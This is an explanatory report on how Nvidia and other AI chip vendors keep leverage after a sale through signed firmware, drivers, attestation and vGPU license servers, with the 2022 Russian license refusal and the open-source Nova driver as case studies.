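# How AI chip vendors keep control after the sale: drivers, security patches and license servers

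## What an AI chip still needs from its vendor after delivery

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for video games. The vendor, the company that designs the chip, also writes most of the software that makes it work and keeps revising it for years after the sale. A buyer can therefore own the hardware outright and still rely on the vendor to keep it secure, up to date and, in some cases, running at all. This reliance has become a political issue because many governments now pay for AI data centers on their own soil to depend less on foreign companies. Snow points out in *The myth of AI independence* that they mostly fill those data centers with American chips.

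Few vendors are in this position. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates that give the American company Nvidia about 80% of the market for high-end data center chips. Its share is lower when measured against all AI computing power, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds. By that measure, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia at about three-fifths in November 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, puts it at over 60%. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks down the last quarter of 2025 in units of one Nvidia H100 chip's computing power. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million units (65.5% of the total), Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000.

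These are estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them error ranges that span roughly a factor of two. They are also changing. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's chip doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Google and Amazon have so far kept most of their chips in their own data centers and rented out time on them, so a government that wants to own its machines has fewer vendors to choose from than the shares suggest: Nvidia, AMD with a much smaller share, and the Chinese vendors. Chinese vendors matter mainly inside China, where Nvidia still held 55% of the market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. By July 2026 domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese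 market, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

### From power-on to a running model

This section uses Nvidia's software as its example because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips. The table follows one server with recent Nvidia data center chips, starting when someone switches it on.

| Step | Who wrote the software | Who can change it | Outside connection while running |
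|---|---|---|---|
| Chip checks and loads its firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia only | None |
| Operating system loads the driver | Nvidia, with part of the source code public | Anyone for the public part, Nvidia for the rest | None |
| AI program calls the CUDA libraries | Nvidia | Nvidia | None |
| Licensed add-ons obtain permission (if the site uses any) | Nvidia | Nvidia | A license server, on site or in the vendor's cloud |
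| Attestation (if the site uses it) | Nvidia and partners such as Intel | Each author its own part; Nvidia alone issues the reference data | Nvidia's servers, unless the site has a special arrangement |

Firmware is software that runs on small processors inside the chip. On recent Nvidia chips the most important of these is the GPU System Processor, or GSP, which starts the chip and manages it afterwards. The driver used to do this work on the server's main processor. The GSP's firmware comes as files with the driver and is not stored permanently in the chip. According to Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, every chip that has a GSP uses it by default. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's engineers describing a driver in two portions, one on the main processor and one on the GSP.

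Nvidia signs its firmware with a signing key, a secret number that only the company holds, and the chip will not run firmware without a valid signature. The chip does this check itself, so it needs no network connection. Even an owner with physical possession of the server and very good engineers cannot get the chip to run altered or replacement firmware.

The driver is the software on the host computer that lets the operating system and other programs use the chip. It too has two parts. The first part, the kernel modules, runs inside the operating system. According to its Linux driver documentation, Nvidia offers these modules in a proprietary version and an open one, whose source code anyone may read, modify and rebuild. For Blackwell and later chips, Nvidia supports only the open version. The second part runs alongside ordinary programs, in what programmers call user space. It stayed proprietary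 when Nvidia first opened its kernel modules in 2022, as *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules* noted at the time.

Nvidia's open kernel modules give an owner some independence. If a new release of Linux breaks them, a competent team can repair them without Nvidia's help. But the modules rely on signed GSP firmware for much of the work, and nobody outside Nvidia can change that firmware. Nvidia also requires the open modules and the rest of the driver to come from the same release, so a customer who had lost access to new drivers could not use the latest public modules with the rest of an older driver.

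CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, sits above the driver and includes libraries of ready-made routines for AI arithmetic. The program that runs a model calls these routines instead of addressing the chip directly. The routines are stored on the server's own disk and work without a connection, but they still make customers dependent on Nvidia. According to Koh, a firm that builds on CUDA ends up with its whole codebase tied to Nvidia, so switching to a cheaper or faster rival is a nuisance even when one is for sale.

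The model can now run, and on a plain server it needs no license. Some additional products do need one, mainly software that divides one chip among several virtual machines. These products get temporary permission from a license server, a computer that grants the use of software features and can stop granting it.

### Attestation

Attestation is a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and runs approved software. It mostly serves people who run sensitive work on machines they do not control. For example, a hospital that rents chips from a cloud company may want proof, before it sends patient records, that nobody has tampered with the chips.

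A developer on Nvidia's forum describes the steps in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The verifier, the program that runs the check, first generates a random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The driver then gets signed measurements from the GSP, which are in effect fingerprints of the firmware and driver now in use. The verifier fetches the chip's certificate, confirms that it is valid and that Nvidia has not revoked it, and uses it to check the signature on the report. Finally, it compares the fingerprints with the values that an untouched system should produce.

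Two of these steps need information that only Nvidia has. Nvidia runs one service for the reference values (RIM, for Reference Integrity Manifest) and another for the status of certificates (OCSP, after the standard protocol for such queries). A third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), runs the whole check in Nvidia's cloud for customers who prefer that. A customer can run the verifier on its own machine instead, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still lists the RIM and OCSP services among the components. Intel, which supports a local verifier in its own attestation product, says that the local version removes the live call to NRAS but still takes all its reference values and certificate information from Nvidia.

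The certificate query times out at an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks. Nvidia's Trust Outpost product avoids this by keeping copies of the RIM and OCSP data on the customer's premises. The customer still needs Nvidia's consent, however. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* states that access to the product "requires appropriate agreements with NVIDIA."

A server runs normally without attestation unless its operator makes something else depend on the check. In the setup Nvidia describes for protected workloads, a broker releases secrets, such as the key to an encrypted software image, only after the chip passes. If the check fails, the workload that needs the key does not start.

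### Four kinds of leverage

The firmware, the driver and the CUDA libraries don't need to contact Nvidia to keep working. **A chip with working software normally keeps running if updates end**, and it will still run today's model next year. A vendor therefore can't switch off a country's data center by closing its download page. It can take four kinds of action, which differ a good deal in how fast they take effect and how well a customer can prepare for them.

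An *immediate stop* makes something that works today fail within hours or weeks, and it requires a component that depends on renewed permission. The clearest example is a license server that stops renewing licenses. An attestation service that rejected a customer's chips could have a similar effect on workloads whose keys depend on it. Snow warns more broadly that subscription contracts let companies update or disable systems remotely, which is true of services the company runs itself. Stopping a chip that a customer owns and runs on plain drivers would take a kill switch, a feature that lets someone disable the chip remotely. Whether any chip has one is disputed, and that question belongs with the discussion of Nvidia's location checks.

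*Slow decay* happens when the chip still runs but its software no longer gets updates. The most pressing loss is the security patch, a new version of the driver or firmware that fixes a flaw an attacker could exploit. A server that still uses its 2026 driver in 2029 does its old work as fast as ever, but every flaw that researchers publish in those three years stays unpatched, and newer AI programs may no longer work with it. The harm depends on how long the hardware would have lasted anyway. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, so a customer who loses updates one year after delivery has perhaps two to five years of declining use left. An air-gapped site can tolerate old software better than one connected to the internet.

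*Refusal of new hardware or features* doesn't affect the machines a customer already has, but it limits what the customer can add. Saudi Arabia received preliminary approval for 18,000 Nvidia chips during President Trump's visit in May 2025, and Snow found the purchase still waiting for final American approval months later. No chip in the country stopped working, but the delay was serious for a government that planned to buy several hundred thousand over five years. Each generation of chips far outperforms the last, so a customer who is refused new ones soon falls behind.

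The remaining kind is *knowledge of where and how chips are used*. Every request to NRAS gives Nvidia a signed report from a particular chip, along with the time and a network address. Download accounts, support tickets and license renewals can reveal more. This knowledge doesn't stop anyone from using a chip by itself, but a vendor, or a government that can demand the vendor's records, can use it to identify which customer to cut off and to detect chips in countries where they should not be.

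### What a vendor can do, may do and must do

So far "leverage" has meant the technical power that a vendor's keys, servers and update channels provide, not its contractual rights. A license agreement may allow Nvidia to end support under certain conditions, or may commit it to several years of updates, but neither clause changes what Nvidia can technically do with its signing key. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's technical and contractual decisions set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. The danger, in Marciniak's view, is greatest where the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists. Marciniak writes about the rights of individuals, but the same test applies quite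 well to states. A ministry with one chip supplier meets the first two conditions almost by definition, and whether it meets the other two depends on what it wrote into the contract.

A vendor's home government can also order it to act, even against its own commercial interest. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists both export controls, the rules under which a government licenses or forbids supply abroad, and "compelled cooperation" by foreign providers among the reasons why states want their own AI capacity. When the US government restricted Nvidia's best chips, the company designed weaker ones for China that complied with the rules. The government then banned two of these, the A800 and H800, in October 2023, and a further model, the H20, in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while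 they were legal. A customer can therefore have good reason to trust Nvidia's commercial motives and still know little about what the United States will do. Data held by US companies raises the same problem. Snow reports that Microsoft, when pressed by French legislators, could not promise that French citizens' data would never go to the United States without French approval.

A government can block a sale whatever the chip's design, but it can disable a chip that is already abroad only if the vendor has a technical means of doing so. The vendor may have none if the chip is in a disconnected server with plain drivers. The government could order the vendor to build one into a later release. Nvidia ships its GSP firmware and driver together, so a customer who wanted the security patches in that release would also have to install the disabling feature.

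## Nvidia's license servers and the Russian customers of 2022

The main Nvidia product that depends on a license server lets several virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on a larger server, share one chip. Each virtual machine runs as if it had a complete chip, and Nvidia calls its share a virtual GPU, or vGPU. Companies use vGPUs for remote office desktops, engineering workstations, cloud gaming and AI programs that don't need a whole chip.

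A vGPU without a license runs normally at first, then slows down, and is almost unusable after a day. In July 2022 Nvidia stopped selling and renewing these licenses in Russia, a rare case of a vendor using licensing against a whole country.

### From purchase to lease

The customer first buys an entitlement, the right to use a certain number of licenses for a certain period. It appears in Nvidia's Licensing Portal, a website where the customer's administrator assigns the licenses to a license server. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Renewal*, customers must renew annual subscriptions, and Nvidia sends the first reminder 90 to 120 days before they expire. Nvidia's current software contract also lists perpetual licenses for some products (Nvidia, 2026).

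The license server can run on Nvidia's portal or in the customer's own data center. Nvidia entirely manages the portal version, called the Cloud License Service, and customers can't even restart it, according to Nvidia's FAQ. Customers run the other version, the Delegated License Service, themselves. Nvidia's license system guide describes this server as "fully disconnected" from the portal, so the administrator has to download a license file from the portal and load it by hand.

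The administrator then generates a client configuration token, a small file that identifies the license server to use, and copies it to every virtual machine. Nvidia's early tokens were valid for only 30 days, but the default is now twelve years, so a token is unlikely to expire during the life of the hardware.

When a virtual machine boots, it uses its token to find the server and checks out a license from the customer's pool. It holds the license on a lease, which it has to renew while it runs, and normally returns the license at shutdown so that another machine can use it. In an example from Nvidia's guide, the lease lasts one day and the renewal period is 20%, so the machine tries to renew every 4.8 hours. If it can't reach the server, it has another 19.2 hours before the lease runs out.

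Administrators can change the length of the lease within limits. Nvidia (2025) describes virtual machines that went down without returning their licenses, which then stayed checked out for seven days. An offline option lets a machine keep its license while it is switched off. Nvidia also makes it harder to stretch a lease by setting a machine's clock back. According to its *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), a machine can't get a license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, a limit intended to protect against clocks that run backward.

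### One virtual machine without a license

Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* lists the penalties for running release 16 of the vGPU software without a license. The machine starts at full speed. After 20 minutes, the driver caps its graphics at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA. After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames per second, CUDA calls fail, and limits on the chip's resources prevent some programs from starting or running correctly. Nvidia documented the same penalties for release 14, the 2022 version, so they applied when the company stopped renewing Russian licenses.

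In a newer edition of the guide, Nvidia still states that performance falls after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours, but no longer states by how much, so the exact frame rates may have changed. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, which uses the product's older brand name, also lists the cap of 3 frames per second and the disabling of CUDA.

The table shows what happens to a virtual machine with a one-day lease. Its license server stops granting licenses on a Monday morning, and the operator restarts the machine when the lease expires.

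| Time | What happens | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The machine renews its lease | Full |
| Monday 08:05 | The server stops granting licenses | Full |
| Monday 12:48 | The machine tries to renew and fails | Full |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The lease expires and the operator restarts the machine | Full |
| Tuesday 08:20 | The machine has run for 20 minutes without a license | 15 frames per second, slower CUDA |
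| Wednesday 08:00 | The machine has run for 24 hours without a license | 3 frames per second, CUDA calls fail |

The frame rate hardly matters to an AI program, but losing CUDA stops it. A model answering questions on this virtual machine would slow down on Tuesday morning and stop on Wednesday, two days after the last successful license renewal.

Nvidia counts the 20 minutes and the 24 hours from when the machine boots, which is why the restart matters in the example. If the operator had left the machine running, it would already have been past the 24-hour mark when its lease expired, and the heavier penalties might have applied at once. But an operator who restarted it on Monday afternoon, hoping to fix the failed renewal, would normally give up the rest of the lease and bring the slowdown forward by most of a day. The restrictions end as soon as the machine gets a license.

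### Who hosts the server

Nvidia could start this sequence at any time by refusing the next lease renewal for a customer that relies on the cloud-hosted service. A network failure or a government order to block the service would have the same effect. The customer would have about a day to react with the lease in Nvidia's example, or up to a week with a long lease.

A customer with an on-site server is much better protected. Nvidia has no connection to that server, which keeps granting and renewing leases from the file the administrator loaded. Since version 3.4 of the license system, and still in version 4.0, that file expires three years after it is downloaded. If a ministry buys a five-year subscription in January 2027 and downloads the file that month, the file will expire in January 2030, and the ministry will need a new one from Nvidia's portal. Nvidia or the US government could then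 cut the ministry off by withholding the new file, even though the ministry had fully paid for two more years. An administrator who downloaded a new file every year would always have at least two years in reserve.

Keeping an older license server with no such limit only partly solves the problem. The vGPU software from release 18 onward needs version 3.4 or later of the on-site server, so a customer who wants current drivers has to accept the three-year files too.

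The entitlement can end before the file does. Virtual machines with no network connection use node-locked licenses. A node-locked license is a file tied to the hardware address of one machine's network interface, and it needs neither a server nor renewal. Nvidia says it expires on the same day as the entitlement, and the administrator can't choose a later date. Leased licenses come from the same entitlements, so presumably a server can't renew them beyond that day either. A customer with an annual subscription therefore has at most a year before its licenses expire, wherever its license server is.

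Some routine repairs also require Nvidia's portal. For example, an administrator can release stuck licenses in bulk only five times before the on-site server needs a reset token from the portal. If a server upgrade fails and the administrator restores the old version from a backup, the server also needs a reset token before it can generate new client tokens. Neither problem stops machines that already have working tokens, but a site that lost access to the portal would find it harder to recover from accidents or add machines.

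The choice of server also affects what Nvidia knows. Lease records include each virtual machine's name, hardware address and network address, and the times it borrowed and returned its license. These records are on Nvidia's portal if the customer uses the cloud-hosted service, but an on-site server keeps them with the customer unless an administrator exports them for Nvidia's support staff.

### Most AI training needs no license server

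All of this applies only where Nvidia's software checks for a license. In other cases the license is only a contractual requirement, and the chip runs the same without one. Nvidia's status command shows such a chip as licensed even when it hasn't checked out a license.

Large AI training clusters mostly run on bare metal, where the operating system runs directly on the server without virtual machines. These clusters need no license for the driver or for CUDA. Many of their operators buy Nvidia AI Enterprise, a paid bundle of AI software and support. Nvidia states that AI Enterprise customers have to install the license system only if they use its vGPU for Compute drivers, the version of the product for AI and other calculations. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clouds, summarizes the rules the same way. The table below combines Rafay's summary with Nvidia's list.

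| Use of the chip | How Nvidia enforces the license | Effect of a refused renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among virtual desktops or workstations | Software | Slowdown after 20 minutes, failing CUDA calls after 24 hours |
| Shared among virtual machines for AI (vGPU for Compute) | Software | Probably the same |
| Whole chip for professional 3D graphics | Software | Slowdown after 20 minutes, heavier restrictions after 24 hours |
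| Whole chip for ordinary PC applications | Contract only | No technical effect |
| AI on bare metal with AI Enterprise | Contract only | Loss of support and of access to Nvidia's software catalog |
| AI on bare metal with free software | No license needed | None |

Even within a single product, the software may enforce only part of what the contract requires. A company that runs PC applications for many users on one shared virtual machine needs an Nvidia license for each user, but the software checks for only one license.

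Nvidia's newest large systems are even less exposed. Rafay says the GH200 and GB200, which combine an Nvidia processor with its AI chips, don't support vGPUs and run only on bare metal. It also says that some versions of the H100 and H200 chips come with a five-year AI Enterprise subscription, while buyers of the later B200 and B300 must pay for one separately.

A national AI data center that trains large models on whole servers could therefore lose every vGPU license with little effect on its work. One that serves many small users, such as universities and public agencies that each need a fraction of a chip, could lose a large part of its capacity within days. It could still give each user a whole chip, but then far fewer people could work at once.

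### The retirement of the old license server

Nvidia also used the portal to move all its vGPU customers from an older license server, which they installed on their own machines, to the current system. Nvidia (2022) announced on August 31, 2022 that the old server would reach its end of life on July 31, 2023. After that date, Nvidia would provide no new features, bug fixes, security updates, downloads or technical support for it. In its FAQ, the reason Nvidia gives customers to migrate is simply that the old server is approaching its end of life.

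The old servers kept working in what Nvidia calls read-only mode, so virtual machines could still get the licenses already stored there. But administrators could no longer use the portal to change those licenses, create another server of the old kind or download their license files again, even if the computer hosting the old server broke down. They could still convert the old server to the new system, though this also required Nvidia's portal.

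Driver compatibility added to the pressure to migrate. Release 14 was the last to support the old license server, and releases before 13 couldn't use the new one. A customer on release 11 therefore had to upgrade its drivers before it could migrate, and a customer who refused to migrate could never go beyond release 14. For most companies this was a chore, and they had eleven months' notice. A customer without access to the portal would have kept a working license server but had no way to move to newer drivers, so its systems would have kept running while gradually becoming outdated.

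The same thing could happen again, since Nvidia now has a formal end-of-life policy for the on-site version of the new license server. Nvidia can also choose to drop a license requirement. According to Nvidia's *License Server Overview (Legacy)*, customers of Omniverse, its platform for 3D simulation, have not needed a license server since May 2026, when the company made the product free.

### Russia in 2022

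Nvidia stopped selling hardware in Russia in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Chips already in Russian data centers kept working. Around the end of June, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Nvidia was also refusing to renew vGPU licenses for cloud gaming companies, according to Tech Beastz's *Sberbank and Yandex may start having problems* (2022). Later accounts date the stop to July. Kholodnova, in *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia*, writes that Nvidia stopped both selling and extending the licenses that month.

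Cloud gaming depends heavily on sharing chips. The game runs on a server in a data center, which sends the picture to the player over the internet. A powerful chip can handle several players at once. Andreikovets, citing Kommersant, reports in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* that a server with two Nvidia cards could serve eight players with the licenses and only two without them. A drop from four players per card to one is what one would expect if the cards still worked but operators could no longer divide them.

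With this loss, a company with 1,000 simultaneous players would need 500 servers instead of 125. Normally it could buy more chips, but Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in March. Andreikovets adds that prices for cloud gaming in Russia began to rise after the decision.

The figures probably describe a server whose licenses had run out, rather than every Russian server in July 2022. Nvidia refused to renew licenses, but neither Andreikovets nor Kholodnova mentions it canceling any that were still valid. A company that had renewed an annual subscription in June could have expected to use it until June 2023 if it kept access to a license server, while one whose subscription ended in July had almost no time left. Owners of perpetual licenses on their own servers may have lost nothing at first. Only later versions of the license system limit license files to three years, so the same refusal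 today would probably affect those customers too, after a delay.

Russian customers also had fewer ways to prepare than customers have now. Nvidia introduced node-locked licenses for disconnected machines only in release 15, after the refusal. It announced the retirement of the old license server at the end of August 2022, weeks after the renewals stopped. Together, the two decisions would have left a Russian company with an old server, no new licenses and an approaching end to updates, though there is no sign that Nvidia connected them. Blocked driver downloads were a separate problem for Russian users.

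The reports also raised fears for much bigger customers. According to Andreikovets, the supercomputers of Sberbank (Russia's largest bank), the internet company Yandex and the mobile operator MTS used the same Nvidia technology and could run into problems. But a supercomputer that trains AI models on bare metal needs no vGPU license, so Nvidia's refusal could not have stopped that work. The refusal threatened only whatever part of these machines the companies had divided into virtual machines, for example to rent out in small portions to cloud customers. Neither Andreikovets nor Tech Beastz says how large that part was.

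The decision cost Nvidia little. Kholodnova, citing the company's quarterly report (Form 10-Q, November 2022), puts Russia at about 2% of its total sales in 2022. *NVIDIA completely withdrew from Russia* (2022), drawing on the same report, puts the cost of closing the Russian office at $16 million. A vendor would have to think much harder before doing this to a country that bought a tenth of its chips.

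It is less clear whether Nvidia had to refuse the renewals. The refusal came before September 2022, when, as Kholodnova notes, the United States banned the supply of advanced AMD and Nvidia chips to Russia and China. Other American sanctions on Russia were already in force by July, but none of these accounts cites one that required Nvidia to stop renewing licenses. Nvidia may have made a commercial or political choice, or its lawyers may have judged the renewals too risky.

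Little is known about what happened afterwards. The coverage from 2022 doesn't say how many licenses expired, how many players or cloud customers lost service, or whether Sberbank, Yandex and MTS had to change how they ran their machines. Some companies may have obtained licenses through other countries or moved work to undivided chips, but there are no figures for either. A Russian software site carries Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Client Licensing User Guide* (2023) for release 15, which Nvidia issued half a year after it stopped renewing licenses in Russia. The guide's presence there doesn't prove that anyone in Russia had a valid license to run the newer software.

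## Signed firmware and the attempt to write an independent Nvidia driver

A recent Nvidia chip has to load Nvidia's signed firmware each time it starts, so firmware matters to every customer, while license servers matter only to those who divide chips among virtual machines. Linux programmers have been writing their own drivers for Nvidia chips since about 2009, and their work is the best evidence of how far an owner can get without the vendor. Their first driver was Nouveau, and its planned successor is Nova. After 17 years, they can replace the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, at least for some chips, but they still depend on Nvidia for the firmware, mainly because of the signature check.

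### How a chip checks its firmware

Nvidia's signing key is one half of a pair. The other half, the public key, can check a signature but can't produce one, so Nvidia can share it freely. To sign a firmware file, Nvidia runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nvidia then uses the hash and the signing key to calculate the signature, which it ships with the file.

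The method is RSA. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the signing key is a third number, *d*. To sign a hash *h*, Nvidia raises it to the power *d*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder, *s*. The chip raises *s* to the power *e*, divides by *n* and should get *h* back:

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, and *h* = *s*^*e* mod *n*

With *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a firmware file whose hash is 4 has the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The chip checks it by calculating 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the chip rejects the file. A valid signature for the altered file would be 14, but calculating it requires *d*. With numbers this small, anyone can work out *d* because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Nvidia's *n* is 3,072 bits long, about 925 decimal digits, and nobody is publicly known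 to have factored a number of that size.

On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the H100 and the B200, the check happens in a fixed order. The steps below combine the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* with *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the process from observations of the driver starting an H100.

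1. At power-on, a small security processor in the chip, the FSP, starts from read-only memory, whose contents no update can change. This code checks the FSP's own firmware and starts it.
2. The driver waits until the FSP is ready and copies the GSP's firmware files from disk into the server's memory.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of a small first program, its hash, a public key and the signature.
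4. The FSP copies the program, checks the signature and starts the program only if the signature is valid.
5. The first program copies the main GSP firmware into the chip's memory, checks it in turn and starts it.

In the third step the driver supplies the public key. The chip needs something fixed to compare this key with, because if it accepted any key, an owner could make a new pair and sign whatever firmware he liked. Chip designers normally put the vendor's public key, or just its hash, into read-only memory or into fuses, which are tiny links in the silicon that a manufacturer can permanently burn. The kernel documentation doesn't explain which method Nvidia uses.

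The chip checks the firmware but not the driver that delivers it, so anyone can write a driver that does its part in these steps. Nouveau and Nova both do this, and they deliver Nvidia's files unchanged.

Having the firmware's source code would not help an owner much. If Nvidia published all of it, a good engineer could repair a flaw and build a new file, but that file would have a new hash and so need a new signature, which only Nvidia could provide. Source escrow, in which a vendor deposits its code with a third party to protect the customer, has the same limit unless the deposit includes a usable signing key. The other way to run modified firmware is to exploit a mistake in the boot code, which a government can hardly count on when planning a data center. In 2018 security researchers found such a mistake in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch console, and owners used it to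 run their own software.

Older chips reach the same result in more steps. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, chips up to the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, run code at different privilege levels. Code at the highest level can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature before running it. This code then checks and starts the GSP firmware, which runs at a lower level. Only code at the highest level can perform some startup steps, such as filling a protected region of memory, so a driver writer who understood every detail of such a step still couldn't carry it out from the server's main processor.

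### Protection against older versions

A valid signature shows that Nvidia made a file, but not that the file is recent. Firmware from 2023 with a known security hole still has a valid signature in 2026, so an attacker could install the old version and exploit the hole. Rollback protection prevents this by making the chip refuse firmware below a certain version.

One of Nvidia's signed programs, FWSEC, shows how this can work. It is stored on the card, in the memory that holds the basic startup software (the VBIOS). The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* shows that the program can have several 384-byte signatures, with a field listing the versions they belong to. The chip's version number is stored in its fuses. Nova's code reads this number, looks for the matching signature and stops with an error if there is none.

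If one edition of the program has signatures for versions 0 and 1, and a later edition has signatures for versions 1 and 2, a chip at version 1 runs both editions. Once someone burns the fuse for version 2, the chip runs only the later edition, and no one can reverse this.

The published boot sequence involves no date or network connection, so even after a cut-off, a chip should accept the firmware files on the customer's disk as long as its fuses don't change. But if an update ever burned a fuse, the customer could not return to the earlier firmware, even if the new one contained a feature the customer didn't want. A cautious operator would want to know whether an update can be undone before installing it, and would try it on a few machines first.

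### What moved into the GSP

Nvidia introduced the GSP with its Turing chips in 2018. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* says the company moved work from the driver to the GSP to improve performance, since the GSP can access the hardware's internals with less delay. The change also moved a large amount of knowledge about the chip from the driver into a signed file.

*Nova GPU Driver*, a page from Rust for Linux, the project that brings the programming language Rust into Linux, explains that the GSP firmware now handles most of the hardware internals that Nouveau's developers had spent years working out. The driver just sends requests to the firmware. A new driver can therefore be much simpler than Nouveau, but its developers also control less. Gu and colleagues identified 1,588 types of command that pass between Nvidia's driver and the GSP, which gives some idea of how much the firmware does.

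Nvidia's open kernel modules follow the same division of labor. Nvidia says they come from the same underlying source code as the proprietary modules, but they work only on chips with a GSP and need its firmware to run. The proprietary modules can turn the GSP firmware off on chips that allow it, but this gives the owner no more freedom, because closed code on the main processor then does the work instead. Blackwell owners must use the open modules, so they can't turn the firmware off.

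The driver and firmware versions must also match, because Nvidia doesn't keep the format of the messages between them stable. In Nvidia's example, driver version 575.64 installs its firmware in a folder named 575.64, and the chip reports firmware version 575.64. Suppose one version of the driver requests memory by sending three numbers, a command code, an address and a size. In the next version, Nvidia's engineers insert a fourth number before the size. They change the driver and the firmware on the same day, so their customers notice nothing. An outside driver that still sends three numbers will fail or, worse, make the firmware read the wrong number as the size.

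An outsider can therefore either keep old firmware and miss the fixes in newer versions, or rework the driver each time Nvidia changes the messages. After a cut-off, only the first option remains. That is tolerable for a while, since developers at least don't have to keep adapting the driver to new firmware.

### From Nouveau to Nova

Signed firmware held Nouveau back before the GSP existed. A graphics chip starts at a low clock speed, and the driver has to raise it. With the GeForce GTX 900 series, in 2014, Nvidia began to require signed firmware for this, and for years it didn't give Nouveau's developers any they could use. The driver could put a picture on the screen, but the chip ran at a fraction of its full speed.

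Nouveau's developers got proper power management by giving up on doing it themselves and using Nvidia's GSP firmware, which also manages power and which Nvidia lets others distribute. Linux's maintainers accepted Nouveau's support for the firmware in late 2023, for version 6.7. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reports that this also brought initial support for the GeForce RTX 40 series, then Nvidia's newest. The developers tied the driver to the firmware from Nvidia's release 535 and planned to keep using it as long as possible, because a newer version could break the driver. Ben Skeggs, Nouveau's longtime maintainer at the software company Red Hat, wrote most of the code but stepped down before it was merged, so a colleague had to finish it.

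Nova drops the older chips and supports only those with a GSP. It has two main parts. The first, nova-core, starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and the second gives ordinary programs access to the chip. Both parts are already in Linux but unfinished.

Support for data center chips came late. In *gpu: nova-core: firmware: Hopper/Blackwell support*, the Nvidia engineer John Hubbard (2026) said in January 2026 that he had tested the new code on two graphics card chips. The A100's chip needed additional code, the H100's might work but was untested, and Hubbard hadn't "even thought about" the data center versions of Blackwell. Reviewers then noticed how much those versions differed from the Blackwell graphics chips, and by late March Hubbard's ninth version treated them as a separate family. The change exposed several bugs, including a wrong hardware address that would have affected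 the data center family. The test cards for that version were a cheap GeForce GTX 1650 and a Blackwell workstation card.

Nova's code for Hopper and Blackwell was at its twelfth version in June. That month, LinuxBot's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver* relayed a Phoronix report that the older Nouveau driver could already run both generations through the GSP. In August, *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported that the Nova code had landed. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* lists further improvements for both generations and changes to how the driver starts the GSP.

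This code is now in Linux, but it is still some way from running an AI cluster. Hubbard warned in January that patches with Hopper and Blackwell in their titles might still need testing and repair, and starting a chip is only a driver's first task. Nova's support for sharing a chip among virtual machines is also being added in stages. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in November that part of it would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest would come in 7.6 at the earliest.

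Nvidia's own staff do much of the work on Nova. Hubbard wrote all 31 patches in the March series, which added nearly 2,000 lines of code. At the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*, where developers discussed their plans for 2026, an Nvidia engineer led or co-led each of the five sessions. The organizers described the team as people from Nvidia and Red Hat. Nova's development is public and people outside Nvidia review the code, so it isn't simply a company product. But its progress overstates what outsiders could do independently, because many of its developers can ask the people who designed the chip.

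Even Nvidia's engineers sometimes have to work around the firmware. A patch series from May 2026, *gpu: nova-core: run unload sequence upon unbinding*, describes a bug in the startup software on Blackwell cards. Resetting the card sometimes leaves it unusable until someone reboots the server. The patches avoid the problem by shutting the GSP down cleanly, so Nova doesn't have to rely on a reset. An outsider could have written the same workaround, but only Nvidia can correct the startup software.

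### An independent driver written with AI

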